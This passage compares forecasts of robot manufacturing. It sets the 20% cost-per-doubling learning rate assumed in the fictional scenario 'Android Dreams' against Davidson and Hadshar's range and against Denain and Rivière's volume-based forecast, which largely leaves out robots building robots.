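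*Android Dreams*, a fictional scenario about the spread of robots, assumes that the costs of China's robot industry fall by 20% with each doubling of manufacturing volume. This is the usual figure for manufactured goods. Like Davidson and Hadshar's range, it isn't based on a long record of robot costs.

Denain and Rivière use no learning rate, because they forecast how many robots factories could make rather than what each would cost. They also mostly leave out robots building more robots, which they expect to matter only after the first few waves of production.
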